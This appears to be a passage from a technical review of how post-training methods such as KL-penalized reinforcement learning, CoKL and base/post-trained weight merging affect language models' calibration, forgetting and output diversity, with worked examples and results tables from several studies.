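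Chen and colleagues found that the KL penalty mattered little. GRPO had about the same balance of learning and forgetting with β = 0.05 as with β = 0, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. This conflicts with Li and colleagues, whose GRPO runs without the penalty lost about 14 points on TruthfulQA for the 3B model and about 15 for the 7B model. The difference might come from the starting models, since Li and colleagues trained base models while Chen and colleagues, like Shenfeld and colleagues, started from instruction-tuned ones. How each study read the models' answers may matter too.

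KL divergence also predicts forgetting less reliably than the image experiment suggests. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. In their experiments, GRPO training on arithmetic puzzles produced a KL of 70.6 in Llama-3.2-1B with no loss on other tasks, while supervised training on MMLU produced a KL of 3.0 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a loss of 14 points. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, though each comparison included only six models.

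*TMS* (2026) proves that a model's average score on a set of questions can change by at most $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$. The bound holds only if the KL divergence is measured on those same questions, so a small KL on math doesn't limit how much the model's TruthfulQA score can change.

### Whether on-policy training also preserves calibration

Training is "on-policy" when a model learns from its own current outputs, as in GRPO. Neither Shenfeld and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured calibration, and there are reasons to doubt that on-policy training preserves calibration as well as it preserves accuracy.

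Sharpening a model's answer probabilities is a small change in reverse KL, which reinforcement learning tends to minimize. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully successful solution with the lowest reverse KL from the starting model. If a question has one right answer, every fully successful solution gives it a probability of 1. Raising that probability from 0.6 to 1 results in a reverse KL of 0.51 nats, compared with 4.6 nats if it starts at 0.01. A model can therefore stay close to its starting point in reverse KL while coming to put all its probability on one answer.

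The experiments described earlier support the same conclusion. When Damani and colleagues trained a base model with RLVR and no KL penalty, its accuracy on question sets outside the training data rose slightly, so the usual accuracy-based test would show no forgetting, but the ECE of its stated confidence got worse. *Know When You're Wrong* reported that supervised fine-tuning improved the calibration of Qwen3-4B while GRPO made its confidence less reliable. Shenfeld and colleagues found the opposite order for old abilities, which RL preserved better than supervised fine-tuning.

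A direct test would add ECE and AUROC to the benchmarks in *RL's Razor* and check whether calibration follows the same curve as accuracy. It would need to measure questions that resemble the rewarded ones separately from other questions, because a reward for confidence should harm calibration most on the similar ones.

### Collapse despite a penalty

Even when training correctly optimizes a KL-penalized reward, the model can end up with only a few answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective causes this, not a failure of the training algorithm. At the optimum, the ratio between two answers' probabilities is its value in the reference model multiplied by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards and β is the weight on the KL penalty. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies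 the ratio by about 22,000.

When two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.20 and another 0.02, the first remains ten times as likely. Switching to forward KL changes the optimal policy but doesn't reliably help, because the new optimal policy can also be concentrated, as in the example above at β = 0.001.

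GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good but unlikely answers until the optimal policy gives all good answers equal probability. In the example, the second solution would get an extra reward of β ln 10. This makes outputs more diverse, but not necessarily better calibrated. If the reference model gave one of two answers a higher probability because it was more likely to be right, and the grader accepted both, equalizing their probabilities would remove that information.

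*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) links the usual reverse KL objective to both forgetting and a loss of diversity, and proposes other divergences that need samples only from the initial model.

### Penalizing only changes among correct replies

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes a narrower penalty, CoKL. Let Z be a model's total probability of giving a correct reply, and let $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ be its distributions among correct and incorrect replies. The forward KL from the reference then splits into three parts:

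$$D(Z_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,Z) + Z_{\text{ref}}\,D(\pi^+_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^+) + (1-Z_{\text{ref}})\,D(\pi^-_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^-)$$

The first part penalizes any change in the chance of being correct, even an improvement, and the third preserves the reference's mistakes. CoKL keeps only the divergence in the middle part. The model can then move all its probability to correct replies without penalty, as long as it keeps their relative frequencies the same.

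The study trained Qwen3 models on math and then on general chat. The table scales math scores so that 100 is the score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training without a penalty. It scales chat scores in the opposite direction, from 0 before chat training to 100 after chat training without a penalty.

| Penalty | 0.6B: math | 0.6B: chat | 1.7B: math | 1.7B: chat | 4B: math | 4B: chat |
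|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68 | 85 | 26 | 102 | −340 | 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 | 93 | 73 | 98 | 45 | 102 |
| CoKL | 72 | 101 | 75 | 101 | 46 | 104 |

CoKL retained about as much math as forward KL and did better on chat in all three models. In the 4B model, reverse KL retained less math than no penalty at all. Its score of −340 may exaggerate the damage, because the scale divides by the loss from unpenalized training, which could have been small.

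Much of CoKL's protection comes from a method similar to replay. Before training, the reference model answers a set of prompts, and the developers store its correct answers. Later training keeps raising the probability of those answers. Without this term in the training objective, the 1.7B model's math retention fell from 75 to 4.

CoKL removes the part of the penalty that matters most for calibration. Suppose a multiple-choice question has one correct letter, to which the reference gives a probability of 0.6. Among correct replies, that letter has a probability of 1 before and after training, so the CoKL penalty is always zero. Only the first part of the full penalty would resist a rise in the letter's overall probability from 0.6 to 1. The study measured accuracy and chat quality but not calibration, so it's unknown whether CoKL protects calibration indirectly by limiting interference with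 other tasks.

### The reference has to be calibrated

An anchor can preserve only the calibration that its reference model has. Li and colleagues used a base model with an ECE of about 0.1 on TruthfulQA, so staying close to it was worthwhile. InstructGPT's reference model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the anchor would have pulled the trained model toward any overconfidence from that stage. Xie and colleagues saw a similar effect in supervised training, where a late checkpoint was a worse anchor than an early one.

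Some recipes, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, replace the reference with newer versions of the model during training. In the two-answer example with β = 0.1, training to the optimum raises the first answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.917. If each round's result becomes the next reference, a second round raises it to 0.988 and a third to 0.998. Each round adds 2 to the log-odds, so the penalty slows the loss of calibration but doesn't stop it.

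Base models are also poor references for some kinds of confidence. They tend to be underconfident when they reason step by step on math, and the confidence percentages they state are often far from their accuracy. In both cases, a KL penalty that fully preserved the base model's behavior would also preserve its calibration errors, so better calibration would have to come from the reward.

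## Merging the base and post-trained models

Developers can also try to recover calibration after training by mixing the post-trained weights with the base model's weights. This requires no old data or further training. The mixed model is usually better calibrated than the post-trained one, but the improvement is hard to interpret because the base weights contribute their own calibration.

### Linear and spherical interpolation

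Linear interpolation takes a weighted average of each weight in the two models:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{post}}$$

The merged model is the base model at λ = 0 and the post-trained model at λ = 1. A weight that is 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 in the post-trained model is 0.27 at λ = 0.7.

Spherical interpolation treats the weights as vectors and moves along an arc between them. If Ω is the angle between the vectors, then

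$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{post}}$$

The arc is meant to preserve length. The linear average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of 0.71, while the spherical average has a length of 1. The two formulas almost agree when the angle is small, as it seems to be between language models and their post-trained versions. When Hu and colleagues merged the two versions of Gemma-3-12B in equal parts, the two methods gave MMLU-Pro accuracies of 44.1% and 44.0%, and ECEs of 0.265 and 0.266.

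### Why the models in between work at all

Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a network that performs much worse than either. For example, a network can compute |x| by adding the outputs of two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). A second network with the units in the opposite order computes the same function, but averaging the two gives both units an input weight of zero, so the output is always zero. When networks are trained separately, nothing makes their units end up in the same order.

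A post-trained model starts from the base model's weights, so its units mostly keep their roles. Two networks are called linearly mode connected if error stays low along the straight line between their weights. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) found that CLIP, a pretrained image model, was connected in this way to its fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs had made CLIP less accurate on sketches and other unusual images. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, which they called WiSE-FT, recovered much of the lost accuracy and also slightly improved accuracy on the photographs.

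Interpolating between two models' weights can preserve accuracy but harm calibration. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) interpolated between the released and fine-tuned weights of a model that makes decisions about text. Accuracy never dropped below its starting value of 72.9%, and the halfway model was 6.9 points more accurate than the average of the two endpoints. But the interpolated models' ECE ranged from 0.029 to 0.312, compared with 0.040 for the fine-tuned model. The researchers used the fine-tuned model's temperature throughout, which may not have suited the others.

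When the two models differ only in their output layer, merging the weights is the same as averaging the logits. For deeper changes this is only an approximation, but it connects merging to the KL penalty. Averaged logits give each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{post}}^{\,\lambda}$$

If reward training with penalty strength β produced the post-trained model, then $\pi_{\text{post}}$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{R/\beta}$, and the merged probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{\lambda R/\beta}$. Training with a stronger penalty, β/λ, would have produced the same probabilities. In the earlier two-answer example, training with β = 0.1 raised the first answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.917. An equal merge lowers it to 0.803, the same as training with β = 0.2. Merging can therefore reduce overconfidence that comes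 entirely from the objective.

### From the alignment tax to calibration

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* was the first paper to use this kind of averaging to reduce the loss of abilities that RLHF causes in language models. Its main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B and compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on weight change, LoRA and distillation from the pre-RLHF model. Averaging gave the best balance of reward and old abilities at nearly every setting. It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed text was four times the size of the RLHF data.

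The study measured reading comprehension, translation and common sense, but not calibration. Its "before" model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so averaging couldn't have restored calibration lost at that stage.

Hu and colleagues merged released pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, varying λ in steps of 0.1, and measured ECE. They mainly used spherical interpolation. The table shows two of their best results for Llama-3.1-8B.

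| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, base | 31.5% | 0.058 |
| GPQA, post-trained | 29.1% | 0.320 |
| GPQA, 70% post-trained | 33.0% | 0.065 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, base | 46.5% | 0.025 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, post-trained | 50.7% | 0.198 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, 90% post-trained | 51.0% | 0.074 |

Both merges were slightly more accurate than either parent model and recovered most of the calibration lost in post-training. The accuracy gains may be partly luck, since these merges were the best of nine mixes on the same questions.

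Merging helped accuracy more in the larger Gemma models. On MMLU-Pro, the best merge beat the post-trained parent by less than a point at 4B parameters and by more than 4 points at 12B and 27B. The larger models' accuracy also depended less on the exact mix. The pattern is less clear in Qwen2.5, where the gain was about 5 points at 3B and under 3 points at 7B.

According to Hu and colleagues, the most accurate value of λ settles around 0.4 to 0.5 as models grow, and 0.5 is a good default. The two largest Gemma models fit this pattern on MMLU-Pro, but the Qwen and Llama models were most accurate on that benchmark with λ between 0.7 and 0.9. ECE generally rises with λ, so no single value is best for both accuracy and calibration.

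### The cost in instruction following and toxicity

Moving toward the base model also undoes the intended effects of post-training. The next table shows results for Gemma-3-12B across the full range between the base and post-trained models. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. A higher ToxiGen score means less toxic output.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
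|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.125 | 26.6% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.395 | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (post-trained) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The equal mix has half the ECE of the post-trained model, but it follows far fewer instructions and is about as toxic as the base model. Giving the base model even 10% of the weight undoes most of the reduction in toxicity from post-training. The Llama merge that did so well on GPQA scored only 28.8% on IFEval, compared with 73.0% for the post-trained model used in the merge.

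Hu and colleagues argue that merging creates no new danger because anyone can already download the base model, and no merge is less safe than the base model. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B don't quite support this. The equal mix was slightly less safe than the base model on two tests, with a lower score on ToxiGen (58.5 against 60.3) and a higher score on a test of hazardous knowledge (62.1% against 60.8%).

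### An unexplained jump in the last step

Much of the apparent recovery occurs between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, ECE on GPQA rose only from 0.058 at λ = 0 to 0.080 at λ = 0.9, then to 0.320 at λ = 1.

Hu and colleagues also moved Gemma-3-12B's weights beyond those of the post-trained model (λ = 1), and the results make it less likely that the uneven rise in ECE comes from a neural network's uneven response to changes in its weights. On MMLU-Pro, ECE rose by 0.035 between λ = 0.8 and 0.9, by 0.103 between 0.9 and 1, and by only 0.015 between 1 and 1.1. The same pattern appears on GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard. For that explanation to hold, the network's response to a steady change in weights would have to strengthen just before the released model and weaken again just after it.

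Different prompting could produce this pattern, for instance if the released assistant received a chat template and the merges didn't. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the template alone raised ECE. The prompting explanation is a guess, but running every mix with the same prompt would settle it. Until then, the results at 0.9 are weak evidence that a small amount of base weight restores calibration. The gradual change between 0 and 0.9 is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on the endpoint.

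### What a better-calibrated merge can prove

A successful merge doesn't show that the post-trained model kept its uncertainty information, just as borrowing confidence from the base model doesn't. Suppose a base model's confidence in its answers is 0.9 on one group of yes-or-no questions and 0.6 on another, and both figures match its accuracy. A post-trained model gives the same answers but has a confidence of 0.982 in all of them, so its confidence no longer distinguishes the groups. Averaging the two models' logits with equal weight gives confidences of 0.957 and 0.900. The merged model ranks the two groups correctly again, but only because of the base model's logits.

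Merging can also lower ECE without restoring any ranking, since mixing a less confident model with a very confident one tends to give intermediate confidence. If the Llama models were overconfident throughout on GPQA, average confidence was about 61% in the post-trained model and 40% in the merge. If a temperature were used to lower the post-trained model's average confidence to 40% as well, its ECE would still be at least about 0.10, because its accuracy was 29%. The gap between that minimum and the merge's ECE of 0.065 is no larger than the difference in accuracy between the two models. We therefore can't tell from the published figures whether merging improved confidence in any way that a temperature couldn't.

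Hu and colleagues discuss temperature scaling only as an alternative to merging. They note that it can't improve accuracy, needs graded questions for each task and doesn't help with open-ended writing. Those are good reasons to prefer merging in practice, but they don't explain where the better calibration came from.

A proper control would use a temperature to match the average confidence of the merged and post-trained models, then compare their Brier scores and AUROC on questions where they give the same answer. If the scores were equal, merging would have worked like a temperature, and the post-trained model's probabilities would already have contained the useful information. If the merged model did better, the extra information probably came from the base weights. Adding a third system that averages the logits of the base and post-trained models would show whether mixing the weights achieves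 anything beyond mixing the predictions.

The trade-off in merging is a little more informative about the cause. If interference had damaged calibration, merging should be able to repair it without losing much instruction following. In Gemma-3-12B, instruction following mostly fell as calibration recovered, which fits the objective account better. But ordinary merging reverses every change in the same proportion, including changes that have nothing to do with confidence. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* found that averaging different layers gave very different trade-offs, and it improved on plain averaging by choosing a separate λ for each part of the network. The same method could test whether returning some layers to their base weights restores calibration while preserving instruction following.

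### Comparisons with temperature scaling

Yeom and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the missing control. They merged their STaR models, trained only on successful solutions, with the models they had started from. Confidence was again the model's own probability that its solution was correct. Only Qwen-3-4B had lost much calibration, so it is the most useful case.

| Share of STaR weights | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
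|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.765 | 0.273 | 0.283 |
| 80% | 0.784 | 0.240 | 0.263 |
| 40% | 0.746 | 0.143 | 0.235 |
| 0% | 0.676 | 0.093 | 0.232 |

Moving from the 80% merge toward the starting model lowered ECE but made the model worse at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones. Here the better calibration came from lower confidence, not from recovered information. The advantage of merging also disappeared after temperature scaling, when ECE was 0.154 for the STaR model and 0.168 for the 80% merge. Across all six models, ECE after temperature scaling was lower with merging for two, higher for two and the same for two.

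Merging worsens calibration when the original model is the badly calibrated one. EPICAR reduced Llama-3-3B's ECE to 0.108, but mixing in 20% of the original weights raised it to 0.167, and mixing in 60% raised it to 0.301.

There is better evidence that merging does more than a temperature can in work on the variety of a model's answers. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned small Gemma and Qwen models on math solutions for ten epochs. They measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a model solves a problem with probability ρ, this is

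$$1-(1-\rho)^k$$

Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have an average Pass@1 of 0.5, but Pass@4 is 0.94 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. Longer fine-tuning pushed the tested models toward the second pattern, with Pass@1 rising as Pass@k fell. Sampling at a higher temperature improved Pass@k but lowered Pass@1. Averaging the final weights with those from the end of the first epoch improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k.

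Weight averaging isn't always equivalent to softening the output probabilities. But a high temperature adds random errors at every step of a long solution, which is a harsher test than rescaling one confidence score at the end. Dang and colleagues averaged two fine-tuned checkpoints, not a base model and a post-trained one, and didn't measure calibration, so their result doesn't supply the missing control.

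### A merge that made the Brier score worse

Prashant and colleagues included WiSE-FT among the baselines for their learning-rate method, and it did worse than no protection. The table shows the results of averaging the Qwen3-4B model trained on invented authors equally with its starting model.

| Change from the starting model | Ordinary fine-tuning | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA Brier score | +14.7 | +17.5 |
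| TruthfulQA accuracy | −13.9 | −19.9 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | −9.4 | −37.8 |
| Average of four general benchmarks | −9.6 | −15.7 |

This is surprising because a model halfway back to its starting point should usually have lost less. In the other two experiments, the Brier score rose by nearly the same amount with and without merging (1.2 and 1.4 points after training on chemistry, and 6.7 and 6.2 points after training on Galician).

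How the researchers chose checkpoints may explain much of the difference. They tried several learning rates and batch sizes for each method and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score on the new task. Averaging with the base model halves the change in the weights, so the fine-tuned model's weights must move further for the merged model to reach the same score. WiSE-FT reached 82.5% on the new facts, almost matching the 83.5% of ordinary fine-tuning. If the selection favored a more aggressively trained model for merging, the table compares an ordinary fine-tuned model with the average of the base model and a much more damaged one. Wortsman and colleagues had warned that accuracy on the target task doesn't show which settings preserve performance elsewhere. Testing the same checkpoint before and after merging would remove the problem.

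Another possibility is that narrow fine-tuning, such as repeated training on 200 invented authors, moves the weights to a place that has no low-error path back for other tasks. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) took a version of Qwen3.5-9B specialized in classifying the outcomes of customer calls and merged it with its base model. The merged model lost most of its ability on a different task, identifying the purpose of a call, as the specialist's share rose from 20% to 40%. An equal mix can therefore retain most of the damage from fine-tuning. The study didn't measure loss along the path and cautions that its results don't establish linear mode connectivity.

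An overconfident model can also dominate an average. If the starting model favors the right answer by 2 logits and the fine-tuned model favors a wrong one by 6, their averaged logits favor the wrong answer by 2. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) found this kind of dominance in WiSE-FT and got better results by scaling the fine-tuned model down before merging or by training it with label smoothing or Mixup. This dominance explains why a merge might recover less than half of what was lost, but not why it would do worse than the fine-tuned model.

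The studies also measured confidence differently. Hu and colleagues used token probabilities, which merging tends to soften directly, while Prashant and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. A softer distribution over possible numbers needn't make the stated number lower or more accurate. However, if the model was about 94% confident throughout, the fall in accuracy is large enough to account for the whole increase in the Brier score. The result therefore shows that merging can make a model's answers less accurate, but gives little reason to think that it made the model's confidence worse.

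## Which other properties survive fine-tuning

If interference causes the loss of calibration, post-training should also damage other abilities that depend on the same weights. If the training objective causes it, calibration could get much worse while knowledge and reasoning stay intact. Many studies have tested how well those other abilities survive, but few also measured calibration in the same models.

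### Counting forgotten questions one at a time

The usual test for forgetting compares average scores, but an unchanged average can hide a lot of forgetting. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. After training, it gets 10 of those wrong but gets 10 of the other 30 right. Its score is still 70, although it has lost a seventh of what it could answer.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that facts aren't interchangeable, since knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. So they count questions individually. Forgetting is the share of all questions whose answers go from right to wrong, and backward transfer is the share whose answers go from wrong to right.

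On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are only luck. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options. With four options, three wrong guesses come with one lucky guess on average, so a model that gets 30% of questions wrong has probably guessed another 10% right. In general, a model with accuracy a has guessed a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) correctly. The corrected measure is

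$$F_{\text{true}} = F - \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

where F is the raw share that went from right to wrong, and negative results count as zero. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and 10% of questions go from right to wrong, the correction is 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 0.02, which leaves 8%. The paper gives "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't match its own formula.

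The correction is probably too small, because it treats lucky guesses before training as unrelated to errors afterward. A model tends to guess on the same hard questions before and after training. Suppose it knows the same 60% of the answers each time and guesses on the rest. Then 7.5% of questions go from right to wrong by chance (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.75), but the formula subtracts only 3%, so a model that forgot nothing would appear to have forgotten 4.5%.

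Real models seem to guess less randomly than that. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that the researchers think barely changed from its starting model, had a corrected forgetting rate of only 1.3%. Sampling the same model twice would measure this noise directly.

### Forgetting by training stage and subject

Harmon and colleagues tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. The table shows some of their corrected results, as percentages of all questions.

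| Training | Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Further pretraining on math | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
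| Reasoning training of an assistant, little data | s1.1-32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, much data | OpenThinker3-7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, much data, code only | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy, corrected for guessing, rose from 69.7% to 71.3% with instruction tuning. The usual comparison of average accuracy would therefore show no forgetting, but the model went from right to wrong on 8.0% of the questions. Larger models generally forgot less. Among models trained on a lot of reasoning data, no single factor explained the differences in forgetting, though narrow training data often went with more of it.

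The losses and gains were in different subjects. After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-14B gained 17.8% of the math questions and lost 6.2%. It lost 23.4% and gained 5.1% in the group labeled "knowledge", and lost 14.0% and gained 5.3% in "culture". But "culture" consists of only two tasks, on sports and movie recommendations, and "knowledge" mixes trivia with reading comprehension and counting objects. In the group that covers history, law and the social sciences, the model lost 5.3% and gained 5.6%, so instruction tuning doesn't seem to erase facts in general.

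Some of the measured forgetting is a failure to answer in the expected form. The code-trained models often put their answers inside Python code, or answered with a number when the test required a letter. The math version of Qwen2.5 lost 21.4% of questions after reinforcement learning, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random multilingual text. Base models were also given worked examples that the post-trained models weren't. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that the prompt didn't bring out. Merging didn't reliably help, and one merged model mostly repeated words without reaching an answer.

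These forgetting rates are too low to explain the loss of calibration. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.45 on MMLU-Pro. Even if the model was fully confident in its wrong answer to every forgotten question, a forgetting rate of 8.2% would account for only about 0.08 of that. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different questions and prompts, but most of the overconfidence must be on questions the model had not forgotten.

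### Knowledge, reasoning and safety under further fine-tuning

Experiments that train a model on one new task after another usually find worse forgetting than Harmon and colleagues did. Hou and colleagues describe a study of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in which continued instruction tuning reduced knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, with larger declines in larger models. They also describe TRACE, a benchmark on which sequential training weakened general ability, instruction following and safety. Developers usually train on a mix of many kinds of data, which may be why released models forget less.

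How much a model forgets depends on the training method as well as the new task. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks in separate runs and measured its average accuracy on other tasks. With supervised fine-tuning, that average fell by 5.6 points after training on instruction following, 14.6 after MMLU and 29.2 after arithmetic puzzles. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, it never fell by more than 0.2 points. With REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, the model learned less than with GRPO on all three tasks but also forgot little. Two of the other tasks were safety tests, included because earlier work had found that fine-tuning often erodes safety. The researchers report only the average, so the safety scores may have held up better or worse than the others.

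Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly in post-training. Du and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests, while a supervised fine-tuned version refused 99%. When later training erodes refusals, a model is losing something it learned recently, so the loss is weak evidence about how well pretrained abilities survive.

When Harmon and colleagues trained assistants further, their tests included multiple-choice questions on safety, ethics and common misconceptions. The Nemotron code model lost 28% of the safety answers it had known, the same share as for all subjects together. OpenMath2, a math model that forgot more than any other they tested, lost 54% of the safety answers and 53% overall. Safety knowledge seems no more likely to be forgotten than other knowledge. But choosing a letter on a test is different from refusing a request, and some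 of these losses come from answers in the wrong format.

### Diversity of outputs

Post-trained models also tend to give less varied replies. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF made summaries more alike, both for the same prompt and across prompts, but found no meaningful difference for instruction following, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026).

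This could be overconfidence measured another way, because anything that makes a model's answers to a factual question more alike also raises its sampled confidence.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of training. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 replies and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

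| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The supervised stage reduced diversity the most, even though it uses log loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since the Think version learned from the outputs of only two other models. A model that accurately copies narrow data will produce narrow outputs. Instruct started from the supervised Think model and regained some of the lost diversity by training on more varied sources. Telling the Think models not to reason didn't restore diversity on most tasks.

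RL-Zero's average covers many tasks that its training never rewarded, so its result may still fit the claim in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing reward inevitably narrows a model's outputs. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) likewise holds that the narrowing doesn't depend on the particular algorithm. On code, the RL-Zero version rewarded for correct programs kept 90% of the base model's diversity, and the version with general rewards kept all of it. Instruct's reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of base diversity on grade-school math. So narrowing was strongest near the rewarded tasks, as the objective account predicts for overconfidence.

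Narrower outputs aren't always overconfident, though. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes moving probability from wrong solutions to right ones, which is learning, from concentrating it on fewer of the right ones. Both reduce diversity. Karouzos and colleagues estimated what share of the loss in diversity remained when they counted only correct replies. It was 83% on a test of following instructions, between 57% and 64% on math, and less than 10% on one of the coding tests, where nearly all the lost diversity had been in wrong programs.

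On grade-school math, the Think model was right 93% of the time, and taking a majority vote over 16 answers added only 0.4 points. Its answers to each question were nearly all the same, but its accuracy justified this high sampled confidence. On TruthfulQA, majority voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often a misconception. Agreement between samples was a sign of overconfidence there. The base model had the same problem, so post-training can't be its only cause.

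The two problems also respond differently to temperature. A single temperature often repairs confidence on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few possible answers. Open-ended replies have a long tail of unlikely tokens, many of them nonsensical. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that raising the temperature moved much of the probability into this tail before it made the good replies more varied.

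In one test, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name a random US state. No ordinary sampling method produced all the states evenly without also producing invalid answers. But when a filter kept only as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones, the model could name every state equally often with no invalid answers. It still ranked the valid answers above the invalid ones, so its lack of variety on this task came from how it spread probability, not from lost knowledge. The same filter didn't fully restore variety when the task was to generate random numbers.

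Skobelev and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning can also restore diversity. They measure it by collision probability, the chance that two independent replies match. For two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, this is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The collision probabilities of a model and its target distribution differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so if the divergence is 0.01, they differ by at most 0.1.

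Four instruction-tuned models were fine-tuned on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the models started with collision probabilities typically 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human answers, and with enough data all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out too varied and others not varied enough, and both groups moved toward the human level. This fits the argument from log loss, but it doesn't show that the models had kept their original diversity, because they could have relearned it from the human answers.

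A language model is entropy-calibrated when its uncertainty about its own text matches its log loss on human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that all current methods for improving entropy calibration reduce diversity.

### Accuracy and calibration side by side

The table compares accuracy and calibration in studies described earlier. Arrows point from values before training to values after it, except in the last row, which compares two ways of training.

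| Study | Accuracy | Calibration | Measure of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: Gemma-3-12B, post-training | 42.4% → 39.8% | ECE 0.02 → 0.53 | Token probability |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues: six models, post-training | Improved | ECE 0.06 → 0.22 | Token probability |
| Xie and colleagues: Llama3-8B, longer fine-tuning | 93.0% → 93.4% | ECE 0.03 → 0.06 | Token probability |
| Damani and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, RLVR, unfamiliar questions | 53.3% → 53.9% | ECE 0.40 → 0.46 | Stated percentage |
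| Prashant and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, new facts, FINCH | Down 2.6 points | Brier score 9.1 points worse | Stated percentage |
| Shihab and colleagues: Llama-3 8B, 5% replay | Down 1.7 points | Coverage down 22.8 points | Answer sets from token probabilities |
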